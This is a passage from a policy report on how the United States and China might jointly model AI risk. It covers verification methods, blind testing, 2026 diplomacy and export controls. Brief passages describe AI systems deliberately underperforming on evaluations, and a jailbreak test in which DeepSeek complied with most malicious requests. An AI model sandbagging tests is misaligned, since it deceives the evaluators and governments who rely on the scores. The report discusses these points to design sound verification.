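Engineers have built or designed parts of such a system. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that signs and hashes a record of each training job so that tampering can be detected, but it handles only small models that classify images or work with tables of data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taps on a cluster's network cables that would record all incoming and outgoing traffic, so that inspectors could compare it with the operator's claims. The design is schematic and does not cover undeclared chips.

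A less intrusive option, which would not require anyone to read code, is to make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but training a large system across the groups would be too slow. However, developers are learning to train with less communication between chips, and Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

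Where no check is good enough, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require operators to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is reliable, but it also stops all the chips' useful work.

### Testing a system that nobody may look at

Suppose China wants to know how well an unreleased American system does on a hacking test, but the Americans will not hand over the weights and the Chinese will not hand over the questions. In principle, both could load their secrets in encrypted form into a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip would run only a program both sides had approved and release only the score. It would also issue a signed hash of the weights. Inspectors could later compare that hash with one from the system in use, and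 a mismatch would show that the developer had submitted a different version for testing.

Nvidia's H100 chips have such an area, but Ansari reports that it cannot yet handle work spread across many chips, which the largest systems require. It was also not designed to resist an attacker with physical access and a government's resources. Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of an older Intel version. Each government might also suspect that the other's chip makers had built in a secret way to copy the contents.

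The two sides could instead use a jointly guarded building, with inspectors from both countries and no outside connection. They could set that up sooner, and testers could probe the system more freely than an approved program would allow. But people remember what they see, so the inspectors might have to live on site and have little contact with home.

Neither arrangement would show that the system had performed as well as it could. Developers can train a system to underperform, and some systems might do so without instruction. Scher and Thiergart list proof of sufficient effort among the checks governments need, but warn that such proof may be impossible for very advanced systems. Even if a matching hash shows that the tested system is the one in public use, a stronger one could be running elsewhere.

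Another option is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that convinces someone a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a system with a certain hash got a certain score, and no one would need to trust a chip or a building. But these proofs take far too much computing for large training runs. As an illustration, if a proof took 1,000 times as long as the calculation itself, proving a 100-day training run would take about 274 years.

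Hashing takes little compute and is available now. Before the talks begin, the governments could exchange hashes of their chip records, training logs and test results. This would reveal nothing at that stage, but neither government could later alter these baseline records undetected.

### Blind tests of the testers

European laboratories improved their pollution measurements by analysing identical samples, and American and Soviet scientists calibrated their instruments on each other's nuclear explosions. AI laboratories could similarly test the same reference system, each with its own methods.

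Suppose the American laboratory gets a score of 60% from the system on 200 tasks, and the Chinese laboratory gets 45%. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Chinese testers are probably getting less performance out of every system they test, and the modellers could correct for that. With only 50 tasks, the interval would run from −4 to 34, and the same gap would be weak evidence of a real difference.

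The laboratories would have to test the systems without knowing which was the reference, because a laboratory that recognised it could test it thoroughly and then test its own country's systems less rigorously. Organisers could hide several reference systems among the real ones, although each side would then have to let someone else handle its real systems. The organisers could also train a reference system to conceal a skill they knew it had, and see which laboratory found it.

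### How much secrecy would each side have to give up?

Arms control is surprisingly rare, given how much money arms races waste. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a trade-off between transparency and security, which Katzke and Futerman apply to AI in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but anything more may help its enemy. The trade-off is worst when military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely, and when the technology is present throughout the economy and the armed forces, so a close look reveals a great deal.

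AI in general has both problems. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would not have them, because it would need the very largest data centres, which a government could keep apart from its military systems. This could change, as they acknowledge, if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power, and both trends are already under way.

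*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes past agreements that failed to balance checking compliance with protecting secrets. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons relied on governments to report on themselves. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff until 1991. The outside world learned how large the programme was from scientists who defected. Negotiators later drafted an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because a country could still have cheated without being caught and partly because inspectors might have learned companies' secrets.

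Inspections would be harder for AI chips than they were for nuclear missiles. Under the first START treaty, American and Russian inspectors kept a permanent watch at certain sites and examined every vehicle large enough to carry a banned item, but an AI chip fits in a bag. Inspectors can also miss undeclared work. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and international inspectors confirmed it afterwards. A hidden AI project might employ far fewer people than the Soviet weapons programme did, leaving fewer potential informers.

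Agreements can limit what inspectors learn. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew over each other's territory with cameras whose resolution they had agreed on in advance, and the country being observed could insist on supplying the aircraft. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could similarly carry equipment that counts chips but cannot read the data on them.

The checks may not have to be very good if both sides fear a race. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the rival is holding back. Holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better whenever p is above 11%. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival was holding back, and at 9.9 it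 would need to be 91% sure. A joint model that persuaded both governments that racing was dangerous would therefore reduce the inspection they needed.

### Would joint work spread dangerous know-how?

Many American officials would object that helping China make its AI safer could also make it stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains this objection. A test of how well a system can hack could help a developer train it to hack better. Research into how AI systems work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies that cannot buy the best chips. Even a gain in safety could backfire if it encouraged an army to rely on systems that were still not safe enough.

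RAND draws a comparison with permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the idea with the Soviet Union but withheld help from Pakistan, fearing that Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness. On AI, RAND recommends keeping to less technical subjects, such as incident reporting and how to define red lines. It accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that a delay of even a few months could matter.

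Bucknall and colleagues, researchers based mainly in Britain, Europe and North America, use different criteria. They ask whether cooperation in a given area would advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse.

| Area of cooperation | Their judgement | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Less challenging | Engineers may have to reveal details of their hardware, or could insert a hidden flaw |
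| Shared protocols and good practice | Less challenging | Governments may bend the standards to suit their own industries |
| Shared computers and software | More challenging | A partner could use them to build stronger AI, or tamper with them |
| Tests of AI systems | More challenging | Ways of drawing out a system's full ability could improve a rival's systems |

Supporters of cooperation on verification consider it suitable even though it is a technical subject, because confirming a claim, such as how much computing a training run used, does not usually make anyone's AI more capable. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has Chinese and Western authors, also argues that verification could widen the range of risks the two countries can cooperate on.

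These are judgements by researchers who favour cooperation, and they do not measure how much know-how would leak, but they suggest an order of work for a joint model. The two sides could start with ways to confirm chip counts and training records, and build the software for running tests before they exchange any dangerous test questions. They could share questions that test harmless abilities. For hacking or biology, each side could keep its questions secret and release only the scores from a sealed environment, once one exists that both trust.

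Joint development would also give each side a chance to plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a weakness. The two governments would then not have to trust each other's engineers, but someone who wanted to cheat could also search the published designs for a flaw and not report it.

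## Who could build such a model, and what do Washington and Beijing already do together?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They had not announced any agreement to share data, run a test together or accept any limits. Several international bodies assess AI, and some include scientists from both countries, but none has the backing of both governments.

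### What the two governments announced in September

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the latest round of trade talks had included a first dialogue on AI. That dialogue was the first under the trade consultations, but officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks.

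The trade talks are a practical place to work on AI because senior officials already meet there regularly. But the same officials are bargaining over tariffs and farm goods, so either side could hold up the AI work to gain something elsewhere. The acid rain negotiators, by contrast, had a working group that dealt only with air pollution.

Expectations for the leaders' summit in Washington were low. On 24 September President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House the same day.

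Each government then published its own list of results. The table compares the American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), with the official Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
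| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The name is the difference most likely to cause trouble. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Most researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than people. A future agreement to limit "super intelligence" could therefore be read as covering every chatbot or no existing system at all.

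Berkowitz also noted that neither government had explained which incidents would justify an alert. In mid-November, neither had yet said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The alerts could eventually supply data for a joint model, but only if both sides use the same reporting threshold. Suppose each country has 20 AI incidents a year that cause more than $1 million of damage, and four of those cause more than $10 million. If one government reports all 20 and the other reports only the four largest, the first country will look five times as dangerous.

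Supporters value the channel mostly as a way to build contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that regular communication should come before an emergency. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an attempt to make stable relations last.

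### What Bessent promised and what Shenzhen produced

Bessent made the statement closest to the subject of a joint model in New York on 10 November, when he said the United States expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before their release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. The speech does not commit either country to the further step of testing the same system, which is how they would find out whether their methods give different scores.

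Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and accounts of what they agreed on differ. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without one, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

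The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not mention a military agreement. According to it, Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

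These accounts are compatible, since Xi's general remark about human control could include military decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent's version is right, the new understanding is much broader, but China has not confirmed it in its own words. It is also a limit on how AI is used, and does not need a jointly built technical model. Neither account mentions the session of the AI dialogue that was due in November.

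The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri points out that an incident line helps only after something has gone wrong, and proposes that the dialogue next take up what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such a discussion would give the two governments a reason to compare test results, because a duty to test means little unless they agree on what counts as passing.

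### Bodies that already assess AI

IIASA had money and staff from both blocs, data that each country's own experts had reviewed, and negotiators who asked for its results. The existing AI bodies each have some of these features.

The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing to a shared scientific assessment. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides its secretariat. Around 30 countries and several international organisations nominate its advisory panel. China backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but *Time* reported that the United States, which had supported the first, declined to do so. The report reviews published research, so it could help modellers choose their assumptions, but it does not collect confidential data or run calculations for negotiators.

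The United Nations has its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals and no more than two from any country. Its main task is to summarize the evidence for governments each year. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the first members, including two Americans and two Chinese, by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, calling the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, so the panel's place in the UN appeals to Beijing but makes it hard for Washington to accept.

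Government testers cooperate in a separate network, which started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later changed its name to emphasise measurement. Its ten founding members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the European Union, but not China. Members have run several joint tests, including one led by Singapore that covered two models in ten languages, among them Mandarin and Cantonese. These tests are the closest AI equivalent of Europe's pollution laboratories analysing identical samples, and members have already had to deal with some of the language problems that a US-China test would face.

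China presented its counterpart to these institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in Paris in February 2025. It brings together existing universities and research organisations, such as Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. So far, its main purpose seems to be to represent China in international discussions. That could make it a convenient partner for foreign testers, although they would still need the laboratories behind it to do the technical work.

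Scientists from the two countries also meet unofficially. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together Western researchers, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao. In Venice in 2024, they called for international research on verification, and in Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines that governments could verify. They can speak more freely than officials, but they cannot promise access to a company's systems or a government's records.

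Singapore may be the best-placed host. Its 2025 conference on AI safety research drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including some from American companies and Chinese research institutions. The conference produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that now has a 2026 edition. Singapore has good relations with both the United States and China, much as neutral Austria had with both Cold War blocs. But the chip dispute affects Singapore too. According to a Caixin headline, the United States put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and other Southeast Asian firms on its export blacklist in November.

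| Body | Do both powers take part? | Recent work | What it lacks compared with IIASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | China backed the 2026 edition, but the United States did not | Second edition, 2026 | Its own model and access to national data |
| UN scientific panel | Experts from both, over American objections | Yearly summaries for governments | American support |
| Network of national institutes | Only the United States | Joint tests of AI systems | Chinese testers |
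| China AI Safety and Development Association | Only China | Representing Chinese institutions abroad | Foreign staff and funding |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists from both, unofficially | Shanghai statement, 2025 | A government mandate |
| Singapore conference | Researchers from both | Singapore Consensus, 2026 | A permanent team of modellers |

A modest way to combine these strengths would be for one American and one Chinese laboratory to test the same system. Many Chinese developers publish their systems' weights, so neither laboratory would have to hand over secrets, although the most capable closed systems would remain untested. The United States would probably resist the more obvious step of inviting China into the network of national institutes, because members share testing methods that could help a rival.

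No negotiating group is asking any of these bodies for calculations. The new US-China dialogue could become such a group, but it would need a technical group like the task force that examined IIASA's results, because a treasury secretary and a vice-premier are unlikely to check a capability estimate themselves.

### A new institute or a joint laboratory

The two countries could instead set up a small institute modelled on IIASA. Scientific organisations in both countries would pay for it, a third country would host it, and its staff would come from both sides and elsewhere. It would build models and organise tests but would not develop AI. IIASA has had American and Chinese member organisations, so it might host a first project. It would have to recruit people who understand advanced AI systems.

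In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues considered a related design, a commission that would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. They warned that politics could distort its work and that it would have little settled science to summarise. They also considered a large international project for safety research, which would give scientists computing power and access to advanced systems that they lack elsewhere. Companies might refuse that access on security grounds, and the project could draw safety researchers away from the companies that most need them.

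A joint laboratory that builds AI would go much further. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, a 2023 paper by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, proposes a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share its benefits and halt such work elsewhere. A version run by the United States and China would, in theory, end the race between them, and both would see the same test results because there would be only one set of systems to test.

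A joint laboratory faces severe objections. Each country would have to give up its most advanced private projects before it knew whether the other had done the same, so the verification problem would remain. Staff would take valuable knowledge home. Other countries might reasonably fear a laboratory that gave two governments sole control of the technology. If relations broke down, the two governments would have to decide who kept the weights. A government that trusted its rival enough to join would probably have accepted a simpler limit already.

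An institute that only builds models would avoid most of this but still face legal obstacles. When the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research and left out critical and emerging technologies. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, so an American modeller might need a licence to explain some chip data to a Chinese colleague in the same office. China is also cautious. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States.

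The institute could start with public data and published weights, which would raise fewer of these problems. But if it used only public information, it might never learn about the unreleased systems that matter most for an AI limit.

### Testing each other without cooperation

The US government already tests Chinese systems on its own. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof of American dominance.

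The measurements may well be sound, but an American agency chose the tests, and that agency belongs to the department that restricts chip exports to China. A Chinese official who doubted the 8% would have no easy way to check it. Chinese testers could repeat the half of the comparison that used DeepSeek's published weights, but they would struggle with the other half because most of the American models in it are not offered in China.

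Running the test jointly would cost little compared with any of the proposed institutions. Both sides would agree on the malicious requests, the jailbreak and the rule for deciding whether a system had complied, then compare results. If the American figure for DeepSeek stayed near 94% when Chinese testers took part, Beijing would take it much more seriously.

### Chips and distillation

Export controls are a more awkward problem because the United States kept them out of the incident talks, but one of the first figures a joint model would need is the number of advanced chips in each country. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened the controls again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. According to AsiaOne, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered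 few of them while China tries to develop its own. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the chip dispute unresolved.

If Chinese companies hold smuggled chips, an honest declaration would reveal how they got them and expose their suppliers to prosecution. The companies would therefore have a strong reason to leave those chips out, and the model would underestimate Chinese computing power. The two governments might need to promise not to use the declarations to enforce export controls. Washington would find that promise hard to accept, because it would amount to forgiving past violations.

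The modellers would also have to decide which country's total should include rented computing, such as when a Chinese company trains a system on American chips in a Malaysian data centre. Sulphur from a Polish power station clearly counted as Polish, wherever its owners lived. If the modellers counted computing by location too, a limit on each country's computing would encourage companies to rent more of it abroad.

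The two governments also disagree about how Chinese companies have narrowed the gap with American ones. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of industrial-scale distillation (training one system on the output of a stronger one), The Next Web reported. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

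Part of this dispute is about facts that a joint model would have to estimate. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distilling American systems, a limit on American developers would slow their Chinese rivals too, and a formula fitted to recent Chinese systems would exaggerate how much capability China could get from its own computing power. If distillation matters less, an American pause would let China catch up, and Washington would want tighter guarantees before accepting one. The companies' training records could help show which is true, but they are also the evidence that an American court or sanctions office would want.

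### What each side wants from cooperation

Both governments say they want to reduce risk, but each also wants to lead. Bessent told CNBC that keeping American companies' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump also said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance. That position would make it hard for him to accept a strict limit, even if a joint model's results supported one.

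China's official position gives more weight to international governance, with the UN at its centre. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), China's foreign ministry said on 28 September that China was also willing to keep talking with the United States through their AI dialogue. At the same briefing, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement followed American thinking because it dealt narrowly with safety and warnings, and contrasted it with China's broader approach, which includes ethical rules and an international organisation for AI cooperation that China had recently set up. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), the spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not say whether China was changing its position and repeated that the UN should be the main channel.

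In November, Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, responded to reports that the United States had signed an AI agreement with nine other countries. She called AI the common wealth of humanity and opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming "closed and exclusive" circles, according to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The agreement concerned AI supply chains, according to the question quoted in 曾's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). China could make the same complaint about a testing network that included the United States and its allies but excluded China.

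So a US-China institute would probably need some connection to the UN to satisfy Beijing, but enough independence from it to satisfy Washington. IIASA, for example, had the UN commission's endorsement but no formal link to the UN. An institute hosted by Singapore or another country could be set up the same way. The UN panel could review its published methods, while the two governments controlled access to sensitive data.

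Rivalry does not rule out a jointly built model, since RAINS, the European acid rain model, dates from the Cold War. But no European government saw emitting more sulphur than its rivals as a goal in itself, while Washington and Beijing both want the most capable AI. They also "each see the other as the problem", according to the headline of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).
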